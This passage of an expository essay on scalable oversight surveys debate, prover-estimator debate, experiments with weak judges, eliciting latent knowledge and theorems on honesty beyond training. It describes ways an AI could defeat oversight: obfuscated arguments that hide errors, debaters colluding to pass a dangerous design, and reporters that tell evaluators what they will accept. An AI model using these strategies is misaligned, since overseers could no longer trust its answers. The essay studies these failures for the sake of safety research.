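Go players have learned from programs on a much larger scale and without any help from researchers. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 and rated each against the choice of a superhuman program. Play improved significantly after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves were more often good.

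This shows that people can use what a program has discovered, but not how much of it they understand. A professional who memorises a program's opening moves will get a better rating for them even without understanding why they work. The increase in new moves is harder to explain by memory alone, although programs may have already played some of those moves. Since everyone gained access to the programs at around the same time, it's also hard to rule out other causes.

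In science, researchers have begun to examine trained models to find out what they learned from the data. In January 2026 the company Goodfire reported that a model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood relied heavily on the fragments' lengths. Goodfire described these lengths as a new class of marker for the disease. Doctors can measure fragment lengths and test the marker in new patients without understanding anything else about the model. As with many of the mathematical results, people easily understood an answer they hadn't thought of.

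Like the chess experiment, such searches are biased towards concepts that people can name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that machines have and people lack. People have often coined words for their own new concepts, such as "entropy" and "gene". But a word is useful only if people can learn when to apply it, and for a messy concept that might take as many examples as the network needed.

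Language models might be able to do some of the teaching. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model could talk with a person, work out what that person already understands, and adapt its explanations, as a good human tutor does. The lessons from AlphaZero did not do this. They warn that conversational teaching suits cooperative models and is less suitable when the stakes are high and a model might be deceptive. A student who can't check an explanation could find it clear and satisfying even though it misdescribes how the system works.

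### Does anyone need to understand?

Schwartz thinks that science done by machines may never be understandable to people and doesn't have to be. He was replying to Krenn and colleagues' argument that a machine that understands something should be able to pass its understanding on to a person. He compares this requirement to the old idea that you understand a scientific concept only if you can explain it to a child. By the standards of evolution, a child and a Nobel laureate have practically the same brain, so explaining something to a child isn't much of a test, while a machine might differ far more from the people it has to explain itself to.

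Schwartz compares numbers of connections to show how wide the gap might become. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and a cat's about 10 trillion, while PaLM, a language model that Google released in 2022, has 540 billion parameters. Schwartz estimated that models were growing about tenfold each year and would overtake people before 2030. At that rate, the largest models of 2026 would have had over 5 quadrillion parameters, thousands of times more than actual models, which have around a trillion. Size is also a poor guide to the gap, since grandmasters could still learn from AlphaZero, whose network is tiny compared with PaLM.

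His argument about notation is more convincing. Physicists value symmetries partly because they make laws easier for people to grasp. Electric and magnetic fields would behave the same way even if nobody had noticed the symmetry that relates them. Physicists have also invented diagrams and compact symbols to make complicated calculations fit in human memory. A machine with a different memory would not need some of these aids and might find others that don't help us. Its theories could then be hard for people to follow even if they described the same world.

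Schwartz also expects that whatever people extract from a machine will leave something out, and he thinks the missing part is the key to the machine's power. The chess experiment partly fits this view, since the grandmasters still missed AlphaZero's move in more than half the puzzles after their lesson. But it doesn't show that they couldn't learn the rest, because they had seen only four worked examples of each concept, and chess students usually get many more.

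Schwartz thinks we can admire machines for understanding what we can't, just as we admire athletes and artists for doing what we can't. This attitude carries little risk for his network that recognises top quarks, because physicists can test the network on simulated collisions whose contents they already know, and nobody is harmed if they never learn how it works. The owner of the vault has more at stake, but needs only a correct translation of one ordinary idea, that the diamond is gone. If the predictor's concepts are natural latents or something close to them, such a translation exists and may be short. If the mismatch between its concepts and ours is messy, the translation could be enormously complicated even though the question is simple.

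## Whether an answer can be checked by someone who could not have found it

The vault's owner wouldn't have to learn what the predictor knows if they could reliably check its answers. People often check things they couldn't have produced. Wei gives two examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. Researchers disagree about how far this extends to a system that knows more than its overseer, especially when a wrong answer could do great harm.

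### Checking and finding

Paul Christiano is optimistic. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that in practical research "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, he later said, it was far easier for physicists to confirm that general relativity explains the evidence than to invent the theory, and it is far easier for engineers to test a new computer chip than to build one. The AI researcher Jan Leike makes a similar point about software in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Programmers miss many bugs, but if a language model points to a line of code and an input that makes it fail, they can easily judge whether the bug is real.

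Christiano was responding to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which argues that people can't check the outputs that matter most. By these, Yudkowsky means plans powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He argues that if people can't already carry out such a plan, it must rely on something they don't know, so they can't work out all its consequences. He imagines showing an air conditioner design to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody had discovered yet.

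But they could switch it on and feel the air. Many of Christiano's examples also allow this kind of trial, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with plans that nobody can safely try first. Even when a trial is safe, it tests only what people think to check. Millions of owners could tell that their refrigerators and air conditioners kept things cold, but manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons in these machines for more than forty years before chemists realised that the gases could damage the ozone layer.

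John Wentworth, the researcher behind the natural abstraction hypothesis, thinks the examples used to show that checking is easier than finding are a biased sample. Computer scientists call problems whose solutions are quick to check NP problems, and most believe that some of them are slow to solve. But these problems were chosen because their solutions are easy to check, so they don't show that checking is easier in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the problem of finding a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

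Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. If it isn't obvious that the program stops, the customer can send it back and ask for another. Wentworth was more worried about a programmer who tries to deceive the customer with a program that only seems sure to stop. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that this disagreement explains most of their other disagreements. If he came to think that solutions were generally easy to verify, his views on AI would mostly look like Christiano's.

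Christiano also makes the narrower claim that even if a product is hard to check, it's usually easy to check a specific claim that something is wrong with it. After looking at some results from a contest for code that looks innocent but does something malicious, he thought laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Wentworth answered that people would tend to overlook any flaw too subtle for them to verify, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence. He also thinks juries often can't tell when one lawyer has found a real problem in the other's case. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to notice, since the question is whether checking is ever hard compared with finding, not whether some flaw is impossible to notice. His narrower claim is more plausible than the general one, but it's useful to an overseer only if somebody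 can find the flaw and has a reason to report it.

### What a proof checker certifies

Formal proof is the best case for checking, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a flaw. In a language such as Lean, a proof is code in which every step must follow from axioms, definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step. It makes no difference whether a person, a language model or a random search produced the proof, or whether its author was trying to deceive. The kernel could have a bug or the computer could make an error, but running several independent checkers reduces that risk.

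The kernel certifies only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, which saves programmers from having to treat it as a special case. The statement "some real number x satisfies 1/x = 0" therefore has a valid proof, with x = 0, although a mathematician would normally call it false. A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the kernel will accept the proof.

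Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. A proof can be too long for anyone to read even when its statement is only a few lines, plus the definitions it depends on. But if a system writes both, somebody has to understand the subject well enough to notice a subtly wrong definition.

Writing the right statement to prove can be much harder outside mathematics. Programmers can prove that software meets a formal specification, but a specification that covers everything they want may take as much work to write as the software itself. To prove that a plan keeps the diamond in the vault, the owner would need a formal model of the room, the camera and any possible thief. The proof would apply only to that model, so it could be correct even if a thief stole the diamond using physics the model left out.

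### Proofs that nobody can survey

In the 1970s, mathematicians were already arguing about proofs too long for people to check. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, so no map needs five colours. Checking the arrangements took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat all that work by hand.

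In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. An ordinary proof is surveyable, meaning that someone can go through it and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody can do this for the computer's part of the four-colour proof, so people accept it on evidence that the computer is reliable. Tymoczko thought the theorem therefore rested partly on experiment. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that people need to survey a proof to recognise it as one, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. On his view, the computer had only given mathematicians a new way of checking proofs.

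Teller's view seems better suited to an overseer who only wants to know whether a statement is true, because people can follow a proof without noticing what is wrong with it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem that was short enough for anyone to survey. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake and showed that Kempe's method could prove only that five colours are enough. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of a shortened computer proof, and a proof checker verified both the argument and the calculations.

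Gonthier also had to define a map. The theorem would be false if a country could consist of separate pieces, as the United States does with Alaska. It would also be false if regions that touch only at a corner counted as neighbours, because a pie cut into five slices would then need five colours. People can understand these definitions without following the proof. But Tymoczko was right that something is missing if nobody can survey a proof. A reader of the four-colour proof learns that four colours are enough but gets little sense of why, and couldn't easily apply its ideas to another problem.

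### Debate before a weaker judge

Most questions that an overseer asks have no formal proof, but an overseer might still be able to check one small part of an argument if something reliably pointed to the right part. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. It is a form of scalable oversight, the name for methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise systems that outperform them. A basic version goes like this:

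1. One system answers the question and divides its argument into smaller claims.
2. Its opponent, another system or a copy of the same one, picks a claim that it says is false.
3. The first system divides that claim into still smaller ones, and the opponent picks again.
4. This continues until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. Whoever is right about it wins the debate and gets the reward.

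Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large software change. One debater writes the code, and the other says that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first debater traces the calculation to show that the value is right. The second objects to one step, which uses a program from a shared library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

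Suppose an argument divides ten ways at each of six levels and ends in a million simple steps. If one step is wrong, an opponent who knows where it is picks the part that contains it at each level. After six choices, the judge checks a single step and finds the error. The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited computing power can use debates like this to settle problems far too hard for the judge alone. But the proof assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent could always find an error.

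Yudkowsky doubts that the debaters would remain opponents. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that sufficiently advanced systems could cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. A system that designed a dangerous machine might promise a share of the benefits to any system that checked the design and let it pass. The debate reward gives them no reason to cooperate, since one debater's gain is the other's loss. His objection applies to systems that have come to pursue goals other than the reward, and no debate rule can guarantee that this won't happen.

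### Errors that nobody can find

Even honest opponents may not be able to locate an error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. They fixed several problems during the tests. For example, they let debaters cross-examine each other because a dishonest debater could use a vague word and decide what it meant only after hearing the objection. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

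In the argument with a million steps, an opponent who doesn't know which step is wrong can only guess at each level, and has a one in a million chance of reaching the error. A judge who checked 1,000 steps at random would find the error only 0.1 per cent of the time. For an even chance, the judge would have to check half a million steps, which would take more than four years of full-time work at a minute each.

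The judge can't reject every argument in which nobody finds an error, because correct arguments would fail too. But if the judge accepted them all, the debater with the wrong answer could win by making an argument so complicated that nobody could find its error, and training would reward doing so.

The opponent can know that there is an error without knowing where it is. Testing whether a number is prime is an example. If p is a prime other than 2, then 2 raised to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 isn't prime. This calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Computers use a more refined test of this kind on numbers hundreds of digits long, although nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers.

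Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two enormous primes is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that no range contains one. Both debaters can run a primality test and know that the claim is false. But to pick a range that contains a factor, the opponent would have to find one, which could take longer than the age of the universe. In this case the judge could run the test too, but most questions have no such test.

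Debaters could avoid the problem by writing out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be too long for an AI to produce, even when the version for an AI is quite short. The debaters therefore have to explore only a small part of the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to know where the error is. One system, the prover, divides the argument into claims as before. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true and how the claims are related. The prover then chooses a claim and marks its estimate as too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with smaller claims until the judge can settle one. In each round the prover gains or loses depending on how far off the estimate was and whether it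 marked the direction correctly.

Suppose that exactly one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can say that each claim has a 90 per cent chance of being true, but that one of them is certainly false, so the argument as a whole fails. The prover has to pick a claim and say what is wrong with its estimate. If we simplify by letting the judge settle the claim at once, a prover who says that 90 per cent is too low gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average gain is

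0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover could beat the estimates only with some information about where the error is, which it lacks because it has made the error impossible to find. It gets a further reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's own answer to the original question. A prover with a false answer therefore gets little reward if the estimator rates that answer as false.

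An honest prover also needs protection from an estimator that casts doubt on every claim. If the prover always chooses the estimate furthest from the truth, the estimator must eventually change its estimates or the judge will contradict it. The prover gains in either case, and the rewards increase each round so that this gain outweighs any earlier losses.

This protection depends on an assumption called stability. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. An argument has stability parameter ρ if, whenever the chance of error in each part is at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

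Suppose 20 of 30 studies find a drug effective and the conclusion depends on a majority. At least five of the 20 must be wrong before the majority disappears. If each has a chance ε of being wrong, the average number of wrong studies is 20ε, so the chance that five or more are wrong is at most 20ε/5 = 4ε, which means the argument has ρ = 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the risk to the conclusion is at most 4 per cent, even if the errors tend to occur together.

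An argument that needs all ten of its parts is less stable. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and no two are ever wrong together, the conclusion fails 10 per cent of the time, so ρ = 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With six levels, that is 4⁶ = 4,096 for an argument as stable as the drug example, but 10⁶ = 1,000,000 for the ten-part argument. For the ten-part argument, the new rules are no better than checking steps at random.

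Mathematical proofs are usually fragile, since one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in much of empirical science. They hope that the important questions divide neatly between these two kinds, but some empirical arguments may also be fragile. For example, a safety argument for a chemical plant may depend on a single valve.

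The theorem also assumes that an honest prover can correctly answer every smaller question its argument raises. This assumption may fail when gradient descent has given a system knowledge that it can't break down into steps people can judge. If the prover has no suitable argument, the rules favour rejecting its answer even if it is right. Rejecting a right answer is safer than accepting a wrong one, but a vault that rejected every complicated plan would be of little use to its owner.

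The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't need either assumption. It is that for any prover there exists an estimator that can compete with it, but the bound on how much more computing power the estimator needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts at each level. For ten parts, this factor is 2³⁰, or about a billion. The proof also constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice, so it doesn't show that training would find one.

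An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in a way that didn't support the proof. Three of the co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version contains their corrected definition. The corrected theorem shows only that rewards favour correct answers on average over many debates, so the judge may still get a particular debate wrong.

### Experiments with debate

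In most experiments, the judge lacks information rather than ability. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate the answers to questions about long stories. The judges couldn't read the stories, but the debaters could show them short quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

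*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a simple baseline without debate. With weaker language models as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested more kinds of question with weak models as judges, and debate consistently beat consultancy. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other kinds of question, such as mathematics.

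A quotation makes a debate easy to judge, because the judge can see that the words are in the story and often that they settle the question. The vault's owner, however, might see all the evidence and still not know what it means. The mixed results on questions without a hidden text are therefore more relevant to the vault than the large gains on questions with a hidden text.

These experiments also show that the effect of persuasion depends on whether anyone argues back. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with consultants that were stronger models, and so became less accurate. In debates, judges became more accurate when both sides were more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI systems are more persuasive than expert human debaters. This makes it riskier to let a single system argue its case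 to a person, and it means that a judge being convinced is poor evidence by itself that an answer is right. Debate could still work if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood when both sides are equally skilled.

### Oversight across a gap in ability

How well oversight works presumably depends on how much stronger the system is than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured this by having language models of different strengths play games in which one oversees or tries to catch the other. They described each player's ability with an Elo rating, as in chess. If one player is rated D points above another, its expected score is

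1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91 per cent of games. They found that a model's skill at each oversight game generally rose with its general ability, but was flat for models too weak to play properly or too strong to gain much from further improvement.

They then estimated the chance that oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, including through a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger one. The estimate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent for finding a hidden weakness in code and 9.4 per cent for a simulated war game. These numbers depend on the rules of the games and on the models of 2025, so they don't measure the risk in any real deployment. But they suggest that overseers shouldn't assume a method will keep working as the gap grows.

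### Judges who know what the system thinks

In practice, overseers usually know which answer the system prefers, and they often have good reason to think it's right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people can check a system under these conditions. They gave 192 participants four difficult questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants first answered alone, then talked with GPT-3.5, a language model they knew to be right most of the time. Its direct answers were right for three of the four questions.

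The participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer, so trying to check it made their results slightly worse. The conversation typically raised their odds on the model's answer more when it was right (by a factor of about 4.5) than when it was wrong (about 2.2), but on average they still became more confident in the wrong answers.

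Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, which is what an overseer most needs, but didn't measurably improve their results overall. Participants answered correctly in 72 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, the participant succeeded through careful questioning, by catching a contradiction, working out the answer from the model's replies, or both.

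In a second experiment, people could search the internet to check a system's answers. After searching, they became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones. Structured guidance from the same system on how to do the research gave no overall advantage.

These results conflict with a more encouraging study from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suspect that part of the success came from a simple strategy: answer the questions you know and accept the model's answer to the rest. If someone knows 20 per cent of the answers and the model is right 75 per cent of the time, regardless of which questions the person knows, this strategy is right

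0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80

of the time. The pair beats the model by 5 percentage points, although the person has not detected a single mistake in an unfamiliar subject. With a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, the gain falls to 0.2 points. A person who knows nothing that the model doesn't would add nothing.

Recchia and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues, who reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Average performance is a poor measure of how well an overseer catches rare disasters, which is part of the job. But these findings are a reason to compare any method of oversight with trusting the system unchecked, as well as with people working alone.

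### Dividing the checking among specialists

A question may be too broad for any one person to check, but several specialists may be able to check it together. A cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease may be able to say with confidence that it isn't a heart condition. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to use such judgments to measure a system's accuracy. For each question, they choose one of the possible answers at random and ask the relevant specialist to confirm it or rule it out.

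A system that is right never chooses the ruled-out answer. A system that is wrong chooses it with probability 1/(K − 1), because any of the K − 1 wrong answers was equally likely to be ruled out. If the system avoids the ruled-out answer a proportion q of the time, its accuracy A is therefore

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible answers, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 95 per cent of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85.

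Ruling out an answer gives less information than identifying the right one, so estimating the system's accuracy equally precisely takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many for four answers and an accuracy of 85 per cent, and 71 times as many for 16 answers and an accuracy of 20 per cent. The method needs the fewest extra questions when the system is already accurate and there are few possible answers.

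Yin and colleagues tested the formula on standard sets of questions. It gave an estimated accuracy of 90.6 per cent on a set of medical exam questions, where the actual figure was 92.7, and 63.7 per cent on a small set of very hard science questions, where the actual figure was 59.5. They also used scores based on ruled-out answers to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining language models, and the resulting systems did better than several designed by hand. But the researchers generated the specialists' answers from the known correct ones instead of asking real specialists, so the experiments tested the statistics and not whether experts can reliably rule out wrong answers.

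The method also assumes that the right answer falls within somebody's specialty. If it does, and every specialist is reliable, people could find it by asking all of them and seeing who says yes. The method saves people from having to ask everyone. It can't find an answer outside all the specialties, such as a theft that uses physics nobody knows. A camera engineer, a locksmith and a physicist could each rule out the kinds of theft they understand even if the diamond had been stolen.

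## Whether a system trained on questions people can check will answer the others honestly

Any panel of specialists would miss a theft that uses physics nobody knows, but the vault's predictor might still represent it. The owner could then learn of the theft by asking, except that nobody can reward right answers to such a question in training, because nobody knows what they are. People can only reward right answers to questions they can check, and hope that the system answers the others honestly too.

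### Two reporters for one predictor

Christiano and colleagues add a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an extra part of the network that has access to the predictor's working and answers questions asked in words. To train it, people let a weak AI run the vault. The AI's plans are simple, and when it tampers with the camera, anyone can notice. People label many of these cases, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels.

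One reporter that would match them is the direct translator, which has a rule for turning the predictor's representations into each human concept. If the predictor has a node for what occupies each point in space, the rule for the diamond's location checks each point until it finds the diamond, then reports whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator ignores nearly everything the predictor has worked out. It calculates what a person would believe after seeing the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted rest of the video.

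In the earlier example, a person who saw a diamond on the screen could be 99 per cent sure that it was there. The translator and the simulator never disagree in training, because the person is always right in those cases. But if a strong AI chooses a plan that is certain to end with a thief leaving a perfect fake picture, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports with 99 per cent confidence that it is safe.

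### Why a few bad labels matter

Suppose people label 10,000 training cases without a mistake. Both reporters match every label, so their losses are equal and the data gives no basis for choosing between them.

Now suppose that people get 1 per cent of the cases wrong in a predictable way, perhaps because they take anyone in a guard's uniform for a guard. The simulator predicts the mistake and still matches all 10,000 labels. The translator gives the true answer and matches 9,900. If each reporter puts 99 per cent on its answer, the simulator's average log loss is −ln 0.99 = 0.010, and the translator's is

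0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056.

Training now favours the simulator. Random errors would do less damage, because neither reporter could predict them. If people pressed the wrong button at random in 100 cases, both reporters would match 9,900 labels.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to cope with mistakes. People could penalise an answer only when they are confident that another one is clearly better. An AI critic could point out possible mistakes before a person settles on a label. Engineers could also look for the few labels with an unusually large effect on what the reporter learns, and recheck or discard them. The more data the reporter needs, the more careful people must be. If 10,000 labels are enough, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, but getting a billion labels without a single error would require a rate of about one in a billion. Christiano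 and colleagues also warn that the honest reporter might need a lot of data in the hardest cases.

They still consider bad labels the lesser problem, because even with perfect labels the two reporters score equally well in training. To distinguish them, they first look for training cases in which an observer would be fooled but somebody else knows the truth. A trusted operator could run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct label. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer who thinks of three at random will miss that one 97 per cent of the time, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets many of these cases wrong.

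But a better simulator could check all hundred weaknesses, as a person with unlimited patience would. It would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that no person could have thought of. Teaching people more before they label the data lets them recognise more attacks, but the simulator would still miss the attacks they can't recognise.

### Penalising the dishonest reporter

If the labels can't separate the reporters, perhaps the way they work can. Engineers could train the reporter to minimise

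loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty measures some feature of the reporter's workings and λ is a positive number that sets how much it counts. When the losses tie, the reporter with the smaller penalty wins. The task is to find a penalty that is always smaller for the translator.

Penalizing complexity could favor the translator over the simulator when the predictor is small, but may stop doing so as the predictor grows. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. The simulator's size therefore depends on people, and the translator's on the predictor. Suppose the simulator takes a million numbers to describe and the translator takes 100,000 with a small predictor. If the translator grows in proportion to the predictor, a predictor a hundred times as large requires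 a translator of ten million numbers, and the penalty selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents only physical fields. To say how many people are in a room, its translator would have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and solid objects.

A penalty on computing time runs into a similar problem. The simulator has to run through the human model to answer even a simple question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But in a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, looking up an answer could mean consulting an enormous number of them, whereas the simulator's work doesn't grow with the predictor if the training questions are easy for a person to reason about. Harder questions would slow the simulator down, but only some kinds would help the translator. If a question involves a coded message that the predictor can't decode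 either, for example, the translator gains nothing. Christiano and colleagues think that well-chosen questions might give the translator a lasting speed advantage, and the problem with the time penalty is one of the few counterexamples they don't consider decisive.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge also considers the order in which the predictor works out facts. A thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera, and the picture might tear hours after the theft. The predictor can work out that the diamond is gone well before it works out what the owner will see. The translator could therefore answer early, while the simulator needs the whole video, so engineers might penalise reporters for relying on facts that the predictor computes late.

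This penalty fails against a more careful thief. He first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor works out that the camera is compromised, it can conclude that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, though it may not yet know whether the thief will take it. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" once it finds either that the diamond will stay or that the owner will think so. The penalty encourages this shortcut if it ever helps in training.

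Two further proposals use other differences between the reporters. The first is to penalise a reporter for working with too many predictors, since a translator is fitted to one predictor and gives gibberish with any other, whereas a simulator needs only the video and works with them all. But a simulator could check that it has the expected predictor and produce nonsense otherwise. The check could be short even if the predictor is huge, because the rules for a model of every atom in the vault, for example, may fit on a page. The second proposal is to compare answers across cases. If two nights have nearly identical actions and videos, and the reporter mentions tampering only on the night when a person could see it, something is probably wrong. A dishonest reporter would then have to pass every consistency test that people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it often could, but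 they say their argument for this is far from conclusive.

Each of these counterexamples describes a possible predictor for which a penalty would fail, but none shows that the penalty would fail on a real network. One possible failure is enough to rule out a penalty for researchers who want a method that works in the worst case. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

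### A proof that good behaviour in training is not enough

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formalized part of this argument using causal influence diagrams, which are causal Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and the arrows into it show what the agent can see. A utility node stands for the reward. In the vault example, the agent's decision D is its answer to a question about some fact Y, such as whether the diamond is there. An evaluator sees part of what happened and gives a reward of 1 if D matches the evaluator's best guess about Y, and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator can't observe Y, the reward can't depend on it directly.

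An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most likely. In symbols, the answer y is honest if

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o)

for every other possible value y′, where o is what the agent observes and P_A is probability according to the agent's own model of the world. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. A referee who relies on them and repeats a wrong call is honest but not truthful. So is one who wrongly believes that they have taken bribes, and overrules a correct call.

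This definition is weaker than an owner might want. An agent might think there is a 40 per cent chance that the diamond is in the vault, a 35 per cent chance that it is in a thief's bag and a 25 per cent chance that it has been destroyed. If asked where the diamond is, the agent would honestly answer "in the vault" under this definition, although it thinks the diamond is probably not there. The owner could avoid this by asking a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

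Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is capable enough and sees enough to settle the question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Under these conditions, rewarding truth also rewards honesty, at least in training. Two further theorems address behavior outside training for "robustly capable" agents, which choose the best possible policy for every change in circumstances they are required to handle.

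Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes errors in training that the agent can learn to predict, as in the guard's uniform example, every robustly capable agent is an "evaluation simulator", a more general term for the human simulator. The theorem depends on Richens and Everitt's result about causal models, so it also holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision, that decision affects only the reward, and the best choice depends on the circumstances.

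Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in at least one other situation. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that it might return any agent that does as well as possible in training. Such a strategy may return the evaluation simulator, an agent that aims to give the answer the evaluator will accept. When the evaluator is always right, this agent behaves the same way as one that aims to give the true answer, so both get full reward. A strategy that selects agents only by their behaviour in training cannot exclude the simulator, which will keep giving answers the evaluator accepts when the evaluator is wrong.

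Theorem 5.2 establishes that a system trained on questions people can check could answer the others dishonestly, but it doesn't give the probability. Similarly, a buyer who tests clocks only at noon could choose one that stopped at twelve, but knowing this doesn't tell the buyer how many clocks have stopped. In practice, gradient descent finds some solutions far more readily than others, and those could be the honest ones. Friedl and colleagues have ruled out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, which matters a great deal to someone who needs a guarantee and less to someone comparing risks.

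They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and so set aside ontology mismatch. This strengthens the result in one way, because the failure can occur even when translation is trivial, but it leaves open what an honest answer would be if the question referred to something the agent's model doesn't contain.

Economists have methods for getting people to reveal what they know. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding anything other than what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object. But the vault's owner wants honest answers after training has ended, to questions for which no reward will follow.

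### Weak teachers and strong students

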